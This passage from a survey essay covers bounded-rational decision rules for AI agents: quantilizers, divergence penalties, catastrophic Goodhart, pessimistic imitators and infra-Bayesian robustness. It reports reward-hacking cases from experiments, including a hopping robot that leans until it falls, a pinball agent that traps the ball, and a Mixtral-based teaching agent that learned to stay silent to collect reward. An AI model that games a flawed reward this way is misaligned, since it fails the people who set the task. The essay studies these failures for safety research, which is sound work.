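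The weighted method did better on the secondary standards, so SITAlign had given up some harmlessness to gain helpfulness. Raising SITAlign's threshold improved harmlessness slightly before it levelled off, but reduced helpfulness. A weighted sum with a smaller weight on harmlessness might have struck a similar balance. SITAlign's advantage is that it adjusts its weights to each question, whereas a fixed weight is the same for a recipe and a request for a weapon. The tests used models of about seven billion parameters and GPT-4 instead of people as the judge, and the method relies on approximations that can leave a threshold unmet.

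SITAlign looks for the best answer that meets its constraints, so it is closer to linear programming than to Simon's satisficing, although Chehade and colleagues present it as satisficing. A satisficer in Simon's sense would also set a threshold for helpfulness and give the first answer that passed every test. SITAlign also adds computation, because it has to complete the answer for every candidate token. It is still exposed to errors in the one estimated score it maximises, and Chehade and colleagues leave open whether thresholds reduce the damage from these errors.

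## Limiting how far choice departs from a default

SITAlign starts from the probabilities that a language model gives each token and shifts them towards higher scores. Any agent can work this way if it has a default distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any optimisation. The default could describe, for example, a person's habits or what skilled workers have done in similar cases. Information-theoretic bounded rationality penalises an agent for moving away from its default, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become.

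### A charge for leaving the default

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed the charge in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011). Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give a fuller account. The agent chooses the probabilities P that maximise

Σ P(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/D(a)]

where U(a) is the estimated utility of action a, D(a) is its default probability and P(a) is the probability the agent gives it. The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from D, which is zero when the two are the same and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The number β sets the exchange rate, so a large β makes departures from the default cheap.

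The best probabilities are

P*(a) = D(a) exp[βU(a)] / Z, with Z = Σ D(b) exp[βU(b)]

Solving this formula for U(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives (1/β) ln Z minus 1/β times the divergence of P from P*. The first term doesn't depend on P. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so P* maximizes the objective.

For any two actions a and b, the formula gives

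P*(a)/P*(b) = D(a)/D(b) × exp[β(U(a) − U(b))]

As β approaches zero, the exponential approaches 1 and the agent follows its default. As β grows without limit, the exponential grows without limit whenever a is better than b, so the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser.

Suppose a cook makes pasta on 70 percent of evenings, curry on 25 percent and a new dish on 5 percent. She would value them at 1, 2 and 3 if she stopped to think.

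| β | Pasta | Curry | New dish | Average utility | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 1.81 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A designer can also set a limit on divergence instead of penalizing it. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) starts from such a limit and reaches the same trade-off.

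### Divergence as a measure of search

Ortega and Braun treat divergence as a resource because they picture deliberation as a search in which an agent draws options at random from its default until one falls in a target set. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the resources used in a search to depend continuously on p, to fall as p rises, and to add up over stages. For example, narrowing the options to one in ten and then to one in ten of those must use the same resources as narrowing them to one in a hundred at once. Only a multiple of −ln p meets all these requirements, so the resources used are proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

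This picture also gives a simple algorithm, in which the agent draws an action from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β[U(a) − U*]), where U* is at least as high as the best available utility. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 1 and U* = 3, the cook always accepts the idea of a new dish, but accepts curry only 37 percent of the time and pasta 14 percent of the time. She considers 4.2 ideas on average before settling on one, compared with 15.6 when β = 3.

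For this algorithm, the logarithm of the average number of draws equals the divergence plus β times the average shortfall from U*. At β = 3 that is 2.00 + 0.74 = 2.74, the logarithm of 15.6, so divergence accounts for only part of the search. The number of draws depends on β and on how common good options are, but not on how many options there are, so an agent can use the same method with a million options without listing them.

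The computation required, however, grows in proportion to the number of evaluations, not its logarithm. Going from 1 draw to 10 takes nine more evaluations and going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more, yet both add 2.3 nats. An agent with a good algorithm may also find the best action without any random search. Ortega and Braun left the relation between divergence and computing time or memory for later work. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends divergence as a stand-in for any resource whose use rises with the amount of information processed, which is a much weaker claim than that it measures time or money.

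The theory also deals with the regress in metareasoning, where deciding how long to think itself takes thought. Ortega and colleagues argue that no agent can fully account for the resources its own deliberation uses. Their agent searches until something interrupts it at a moment it can't predict, and to an observer its choice looks as if it had balanced utility against resource use. This ends the regress but also leaves the agent without guidance on what β should be.

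### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers* (2016). She wanted to limit the damage an agent does when its utility function leaves something out. The agent has a default distribution and a fraction q, and chooses in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by estimated expected utility.
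2. Starting from the top, collect actions until their default probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their default probabilities.

If the last action would take the total past q, the agent counts only as much of that action's probability as fits. With q = 0.1, the cook's top tenth consists of the new dish, which has a default probability of 5 percent, and 5 of curry's 25 percentage points. She therefore makes each of these dishes half the time and never makes pasta. With q = 1 she would follow her default, and with q at or below 0.05 she would always make the new dish.

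The bound on harm takes only a few lines to prove. The collected actions have a total default probability of q, so dividing by q turns their default probabilities into the agent's choice probabilities. Every other action gets zero. Hence, for every action,

P(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the expected harm from action a, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

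Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the default's, whatever the utility function left out.

Suppose the default does harm once in 10,000 choices and q = 0.01. In the worst case, every harmful action ranks in the top 1 percent by estimated utility. Harmful actions then make up 0.0001 of the 0.01 that the quantilizer chooses from, so it does harm in 1 percent of choices. A maximiser would do harm every time if a harmful action ranked first. If harmful actions are no more common at the top than elsewhere, the quantilizer's rate stays at one in 10,000.

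MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better. Suppose another rule gave some action 200 times its default probability. If that action caused all the harm, the rule would do 200 times as much harm as the default. A rule that guarantees at most 100 times the default's harm therefore cannot give any action more than 100 times its default probability. A quantilizer gets the highest estimated utility possible under that cap because it gives the best-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

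Best-of-N sampling, a common way of sampling from language models, has a similar guarantee. The model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it appears among the N, and the chance of that is at most N times its default probability. The expected harm from best-of-100 sampling is therefore at most 100 times that of the unaided model, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

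### When the bound fails, and some early tests

The proof requires that harm is never negative. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when effects left out of the utility function can also be good. For example, a fund manager's usual trades might have large side effects on other people, half of them harmful and half equally beneficial. The average side effect would be zero, but a quantilizer might choose mainly harmful trades.

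Carey proves that quantilizers still give the best guarantee if unlisted benefits have an upper limit, although a higher limit weakens the guarantee. If unlisted harms have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the default or maximising the stated utility. If neither has a limit, only imitating the default gives any guarantee.

He also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Maximisers got high rewards in all three tasks but did badly at what the tasks were meant to achieve. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling but earned reward for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

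Carey's quantilizers learned from the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations, and they beat the maximisers on every task. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on pinball and on a task with a car between two hills. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a bound. It also had the fewest demonstrations, 380 games, so the top 1 percent gave a quantilizer only about four games to learn from.

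### Why a small average can hide a large error

Divergence averages the logarithm of P(a)/D(a) over the agent's choices, while a quantilizer caps that ratio for each action. The difference matters most when utility estimates occasionally contain enormous errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if scores have a heavy tail under the default, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

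Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion choices. A policy that raises their frequency to 1 percent, and otherwise follows the default, gains about 15 points on average. Its divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

The policy could instead raise scores above 100,000 to a frequency of one in 10,000, gaining the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. By moving further into the tail, it can keep the gain while the divergence approaches zero. If those huge scores are errors, the gain is not real. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

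A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion event only to one in ten million. Yet its divergence from the default is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, about thirty times that of the policy that raised the event to 1 percent. So an agent's divergence alone doesn't show whether it is safe. If the default does harm once in 10,000 choices, the quantilizer does harm in at most 1 percent of them. A policy with a divergence limit of 4.6 nats and no cap on how much it can multiply a choice's probability could do harm in about 57 percent. The divergence limit would have to be below 0.04 nats to guarantee the quantilizer's maximum of 1 percent.

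Ortega and Braun's formula has the same weakness. If the utility estimates have a heavy upper tail, exp[βU(a)] grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so Z is infinite and no best policy exists. With a finite number of actions, a best policy always exists, but it may give nearly all its probability to the action whose utility is most overestimated.

The cap limits harm but does not make the agent useful. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses at random, with the default's relative probabilities, among actions that score above a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer whose q is the probability that an action drawn from the default passes the threshold. They prove that if errors in the score are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail than true value does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back down to the default's.

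For example, suppose half of the default's actions are good, with a value of 1, and half are worthless. Each score equals the true value plus an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. A quantilizer picks a good action 69 percent of the time with q = 18 percent, 55 percent of the time with q = 1.1 percent, and 50.5 percent of the time with q = 0.01 percent, which is barely better than chance. In this extreme case of the optimiser's curse, very high scores come almost entirely from huge errors, which are as likely for worthless actions as for good ones.

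When developers train a language model to maximise a reward model's scores, they often add a penalty for diverging from the original model. Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two reward models had heavy tails, using tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, though one reward model gave an ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these 1 percent of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so exploiting them would gain little.

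When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, optimising under a divergence penalty should keep improving the true value of the result. In practice it often doesn't, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because errors depend on true value. For example, if scores are unreliable only for mediocre answers, the highest scores will all belong to mediocre answers, even though no error has a heavy tail.

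### Where the default comes from

Every guarantee so far is relative to the agent's default. If people doing a job cause harm once in 50 choices, the bound on the agent's chance of causing harm at q = 0.01 is 200 percent, which rules nothing out. A default based on past behaviour also reflects past circumstances, and an action that was harmless in a quiet market may be harmful in a crash. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility.

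A designer could train a program to predict what a careful person would do and use its predictions as the default. But a very accurate predictor may leave the agent no real choice. If the predictor assigns 99.99 percent probability to one action, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will still choose that action at least 99 percent of the time. A useful default has to include actions the person might reasonably have taken but didn't, and no data set directly records how likely those were.

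One option is to withhold some information from the default. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019), one default policy for a simulated body receives only the body's position and movement, so it can learn general habits of moving but not where the agent is trying to go. Penalizing the agent for diverging from this kind of default improved learning more than penalizing it for diverging from an earlier version of its policy. This default was meant to speed up learning, and the experiment doesn't show that it would prevent harm.

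### Learned defaults in unfamiliar situations

A program that imitates people can't predict with certainty what they would do in a situation its training data doesn't cover, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how an optimising agent can exploit this.

The argument uses an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Every hypothesis has a variant in which the person starts maximising the agent's reward after some event that has never happened. Both versions make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no data from before then can favour the original. The variant has less weight only because it needs a longer program. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the variant has at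 least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight.

This means an agent can switch to near-perfect reward maximisation with a one-time divergence of about 100 bits, or 69 nats. Over a lifetime of a million actions, this averages less than 0.0001 nats per action. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this increases the divergence needed to switch extremely slowly.

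They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral supplied both the student's lines and the agent's default. The agent earned reward according to how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the design of the agent's network limited its total divergence from the default to 10 or 20 nats.

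When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the agent collected reward by fitting in as many silent turns as possible. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns, because Mixtral predicted more silence once the conversation was silent. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent.

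If a behaviour occurs once in about 22,000 conversations, an agent that always does it diverges by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the agent probably moved more than 10 nats from actual people while staying within 10 nats of the learned model. When they made conversations longer but kept the same limit on total divergence, silence stayed as common for the 10-nat agent and became more common for the 20-nat agent. They conclude that developers should limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

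Quantilizers have the same problem when the default is learned, because they cap an action's probability relative to the imitator, not the person it imitates. If the person would never take some harmful action but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it 1 percent of the time.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about what a person would do that remains reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

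If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person would. Any limit on divergence from the imitator then also limits divergence from the person, and the same holds for a quantilizer's cap. Requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic problem, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

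### Long sequences of choices

A quantilizer's bound applies to one choice. If each choice can do harm on its own, the expected number of harms over 100 choices is still at most 1/q times the default's. But some harms require a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster needs three unusual steps in a row, each with a default probability of one in 100. The default causes it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can take each step with probability one in ten, so it may cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, 1,000 times as often as the default. Over n steps, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ.

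The agent could instead rank whole plans and choose one from the top fraction q of those its default would produce. The bound is then 1/q for the entire plan. However, the agent has much less freedom at each step, because a quantilizer with q = 0.01 must spread its 4.6 nats across all the steps. It also needs a default that gives sensible probabilities to complete plans.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes the intermediate assumption that costs at different times are independent. It gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so planning this way isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Much of this result depends on the independence assumption, though, because it excludes disasters that take several steps to prepare.

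### Choosing q

A smaller q gives a higher estimated utility and a weaker bound on harm. Suppose estimated utilities under the default follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the default causes an average of 0.01 units of harm that the estimates leave out. The table shows the value a quantilizer can guarantee if the estimates are right about everything else.

| q | Average estimated utility | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
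|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best q is about 0.03, and values between 0.01 and 0.1 do nearly as well. But the designer has to know how much unlisted harm the default causes, and rare harms are the hardest to measure. If the true figure is 0.1 units, the guarantee at q = 0.03 falls to about −1.1. *When to use quantilization* points out that selecting from the top is worthwhile only if some fairly common actions do much better than the default's average. Otherwise the agent should imitate its default.

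### Thresholds that move with the options

Simon's agent needs only a test that an option passes or fails, and some order in which to search. Both of these procedures need a default distribution and numerical utilities, though a ranking is enough for the quantilizer, but neither needs a fixed aspiration level. A quantilizer's cut-off is whatever score marks the top fraction q of its default, so it rises and falls with the quality of the options. The quantilizer always selects an option, even when none is good enough. If every route would get the traveller to the airport too late, a satisficer would keep looking or lower its aspirations, while a quantilizer would take one of the fastest routes.

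Ortega and colleagues describe their random search as satisficing and call U* an aspiration level, and MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. Random search, quantilization and Simon's satisficing coincide in one case, when β is very large and the agent sets U* below the best available utility. The agent then accepts every option that reaches U* and rejects the rest. This is Simon's rule for an agent that comes across options at random, but it departs from Ortega and colleagues' formula, which requires U* to be at least as high as the best utility.

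Such a satisficer is also a quantilizer whose q is the share of default options that pass. If one option in 50 passes, it does at most 50 times as much harm as its default. If only one in a million passes, the bound is a million times the default's harm, which offers no protection. A satisficer doesn't calculate this share, but it can estimate it from the number of options it rejected. The more it rejected, the less its default protects it from an option that passes only because the test left something out.

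## Choosing against the worst of several models

Staying near a default limits the damage from errors in an agent's estimates, but the agent still calculates those estimates from a single model. If it doubts the model, it can keep a set of models and compare its options under all of them. The best-known rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result across those models is best.

### What a single distribution leaves out

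Many people would give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin they have tossed a thousand times and for a bent coin they have never seen tossed. A set of distributions can represent how much less they know about the bent coin. The set might contain only the probability 0.5 for the tested coin, but every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 for the bent one, with no indication of which are more likely. The distributions in a set can also differ in form, so the set can represent uncertainty about a model's structure as well as its parameters.

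In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that separates the two kinds of belief. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws one ball and a winning bet pays €90, so that every winning ball in the urn adds €1 to the expected payoff. If n balls are black, four possible bets compare like this:

| Colours that win | Expected payoff | Worst case |
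|---|---|---|
| Red | €30 | €30 |
| Black | €n | €0 |
| Red or yellow | €(90 − n) | €30 |
| Black or yellow | €60 | €60 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. No single estimate of n supports both choices if people value every euro equally, because the first requires n to be below 30 and the second requires it to be above 30. Comparing worst cases supports both choices, since the worst case is 30 for red and 0 for black, and 60 for black or yellow and 30 for red or yellow.

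The second pair of bets adds yellow as a winning colour to each bet in the first pair. Under the independence axiom, that addition shouldn't reverse anyone's preference. Theories that allow for this aversion to unknown odds therefore give up independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

### Three rules for a set of distributions

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule its axioms in 1989. Under their rule, maxmin expected utility, the agent chooses the option a with the highest value of

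min E_P[u(a)], taken over every distribution P in the set

They kept independence only for mixtures with a guaranteed payoff, and added an axiom that hedging between two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. With the urn, for example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth €0 in the worst case, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth (n + 60 − n)/2 = €30, whatever n is.

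Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the option whose largest regret across the set of distributions is smallest. An option's regret under a distribution is how much lower its expected utility is than that of the best option for that distribution. Maximality rules out an option only if some single rival has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, so it may leave the agent with several options.

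For a choice between red and black, the verdicts depend on what the agent knows about the number of black balls:

| Black balls | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | Red | Tie | Either |
| 10 to 60 | Red | Black | Either |
| 31 to 60 | Black | Black | Black |

In the middle row, red could turn out up to €30 worse than black, and black up to €20 worse than red. Minimax regret therefore favours black, though black's worst case is €10.

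That choice can change when a new option appears, even if the agent doesn't take it. Suppose the agent may also bet on yellow. If there are only 10 black balls, yellow is worth €50, which raises black's largest regret to €40. Red's largest regret is still €30, so the agent switches from black to red.

Maximality avoids this, but it often permits several options. AI safety researcher Jesse Clifton and a co-author suggest that the agent can then choose among the permitted plans by another principle, such as maxmin or minimax regret. They add that one version of maximality, Dynamic Strong Maximality, protects the agent from sure losses.

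### A penalty for leaving the reference model

A set has a sharp edge, so a distribution either counts fully or doesn't count at all. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted robust control from engineering, replaced the edge with a penalty. Their agent has a reference model P, which it regards as a good approximation, and values an option at

min { E_Q[u(a)] + θ × D(Q‖P) }, taken over every alternative model Q

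Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. It is as if an opponent chose the model to hurt the agent, but had to pay θ for each nat of departure from P. Ortega and Braun's formula uses the same divergence to restrain the agent's own choices. The opponent's best model multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−u/θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes the option worth

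−θ ln E_P[exp(−u(a)/θ)]

Suppose a firm can accept a contract worth 4 or launch a product that, according to the reference model, is equally likely to earn 10 or nothing. At θ = 10, the opponent lowers the chance of success to 27 percent. The launch then earns 2.69 on average and the penalty adds 1.11, for a total of 3.80, so the firm takes the contract. At θ = 20, the launch is worth 4.38, so the firm goes ahead with it. When θ is very large, the firm in effect maximises expected utility under the reference model, and when θ is very small, it values the launch at close to the worst outcome that model allows.

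Hansen and Sargent suggest setting θ so that a statistician with the available data could not easily distinguish the opponent's model from the reference model. Suppose θ is 10. If the firm had records of ten similar launches, a statistician guessing which of the two models had produced them would be wrong about 22 percent of the time. With 100 launches, the error rate would be below 1 percent. A θ of 10 is therefore reasonable for a firm with ten records but far too cautious for one with 100.

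### Infra-Bayesianism

Robust control starts from an existing reference model. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is about how an agent can learn when it can't store a complete description of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant describe this problem, and Kosoy added in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that an agent is too big to fit among its own hypotheses, because it has to work with all of them.

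An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0 and the rest are too complicated to predict. The hypothesis "every other bit is 0" stands for the set of all distributions with that property. If the agent can bet on each bit or abstain, it bets on 0 for the bits the hypothesis covers. It abstains on the rest, because in the worst case it would lose every bet on them.

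An agent can also hold several such hypotheses and give each an ordinary prior probability. It then assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and averages the results across hypotheses. If an action gains at least 5 under a hypothesis with probability 0.9 and loses at most 10 under one with probability 0.1, its value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5.

### Keeping to a plan

Agents that judge options by their worst case can make a plan and then abandon it as soon as they receive the information they planned for. Suppose Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A yellow ball pays €90 outright. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent is told so and must bet on red or black, and a correct bet also pays €90. Before the draw, a plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, so its expected payoff is €30 in the worst case. A plan to bet on black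 wins if the ball is black or yellow, so its expected payoff is €60, and the agent plans to bet on black. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent switches to red, because the worst-case expected payoff is now €30 for red and zero for black.

The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The usual method is to update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. Red now has a probability of 30/(30 + n), which is at least one third, while black's may be zero. The worst cases are €30 for red and €0 for black, so the agent switches to red.

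The infra-Bayesian update prevents the switch by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The scale λ is the probability that the distribution gave to what has happened, and the offset b is the expected payoff from the outcomes now ruled out. With n black balls, λ is (30 + n)/90 and b is €(60 − n), the expected payoff from yellow. The agent multiplies each bet's updated payoff by λ and adds b. This gives €(90 − n) for red and €60 for black, the same as before the draw, so the agent still bets on black.

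An awkward consequence is that the agent's choice depends on what it would have won in a case that it knows didn't happen. If yellow paid nothing, b would be zero and the agent would bet on red, even though its evidence about the ball would be the same.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed another remedy in 2003: enlarge the set of distributions until the agent has no reason to abandon a worst-case plan later. In this example, the enlarged set combines any permitted probability of yellow with any permitted probability of black among the remaining balls. It therefore includes a distribution in which neither black nor yellow is ever drawn. The agent keeps to its plans, but it now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", although it knows that 60 balls are black or yellow.

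### What the regret bounds prove

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applies the theory to repeated choices, using the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. The city can learn the average total but assumes nothing about how the trips divide, and the aim is to find the settings that do best under the worst division.

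Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Its regret over T rounds is

R = T × V* − total expected reward

Kosoy proves that for a large class of such problems, an agent that starts without knowing the true hypothesis can keep its total regret over T days roughly proportional to √T. Going from 100 days to 10,000 therefore multiplies the bound on total regret by about ten and reduces the bound on average daily regret to about a tenth.

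*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this to tasks with several steps. A household robot, for example, can predict objects fairly well with fixed probabilities but can describe people's behaviour only by a set of probability distributions. For tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows as H√(S³AT) over T attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their learning method resembles the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues in that hypotheses bet against a shared forecast. One pessimistic bettor profits whenever the forecast reward is too high.

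These theorems still assume that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. This is much weaker than assuming an exact model, because the environment can behave in any way that stays within the set, including reacting to the agent's past choices. In the traffic example, the assumption would fail if a new stadium changed the average number of trips.

Kosoy's definition of regret compares what the agent earned with what it could have guaranteed, and ignores what it could in fact have earned. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an infra-Bayesian agent on two slot machines. The first machine's chance of paying could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second's anything from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees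 at least a 0.4 chance of paying. If the first machine's chance is in fact 0.7 at every step and the second's is 0.4, the agent still never switches, yet its regret is zero.

Appel and Kosoy have a partial answer. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret under all of them must earn about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first machine pays at least 0.6, and that hypothesis is true, it must learn to earn about 0.6. But a larger collection of hypotheses is usually harder to learn from, so the agent can't simply add every favourable hypothesis it can think of.

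### How much caution is too much?

Adding a distribution to the set can lower an option's worst-case value but cannot raise it. Kosoy illustrates this with another of Ellsberg's experiments, in which a bet pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from an urn with unknown contents. If the chance of red lies between ½ − t and ½ + t, the bet's worst-case value is 100(½ − t) dollars, which is $40 when t is 0.1 and nothing when t is 0.5. An agent that admits every possible distribution judges each option only by its worst outcome, so it stays at home if every kind of journey could be fatal.

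A test by Aryal and colleagues measures what caution gains and loses. Two machines paid out 30 and 70 percent of the time, and in "risky" worlds the better one occasionally cost the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents each began with one. The table gives results for the infra-Bayesian agent and for Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward:

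| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for the actual world. The infra-Bayesian agent far outperformed a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior but only matched one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's.

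The figures also imply that the trap was triggered about once in 100 plays, for an average loss of 10 per play. A Bayesian that knew which machine paid better would avoid that machine if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4 percent. At 4 percent, the machine's expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.3, the same as the other machine's. A cautious prior would therefore have given much the same protection as the set. The set's advantage is that it didn't require a numerical prior, though someone still had to decide to include risky worlds in it.

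Deciding which models to include is easy for Ellsberg's urn, where the description fixes the limits. In most problems the agent has to judge where to set them, and the choice between red and black showed how much can depend on that judgement. Hansen and Sargent's penalty makes the dependence gradual, but the agent still needs a value for θ. In info-gap theory, or robust satisficing, the agent leaves the size of the set open and looks for the option that meets a target over the widest range of models.

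A set can also be so wide that the agent stops learning. If it includes priors about the bent coin that take arbitrarily many tosses to shift, then after any number of tosses some of them will have hardly changed, and the worst case will still come from those.

### The price of computing over sets

Simon listed max-min in 1955 among the classical rules of rational choice, beside maximising expected utility. An agent that follows it must still work out the worst outcome of every option and choose the option whose worst outcome is best, so the rule does not help an agent that is short of computation. Replacing one probability distribution with a set of distributions adds to the computation. If ten independent probabilities are each known only to within a range, an agent that checks every combination of their extremes must consider 1,024 cases for each option.

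Kosoy's first results and those of Appel and Kosoy bound regret but do not show that an agent could run the algorithms quickly. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a fast algorithm for one special case, in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each fill a ball and linear equations link the action to the average outcome. Regret again grows roughly as √T.

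The learner first assumes that the environment has few ways to respond. It chooses the action with the best worst case among those responses and plays it repeatedly. If the average outcome falls too far outside what those responses allow, it enlarges the set and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T, because each one must add something substantially new. The learner is therefore cautious only about responses that its experience gives it some reason to expect.

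Small changes to the problem remove the guarantee of speed. If the outcomes fill a simplex, the natural shape for the probabilities of a finite list of results, instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP. The same is true if the actions fill a general shape with flat sides. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which choosing is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is hard.

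### Outcomes nobody has listed

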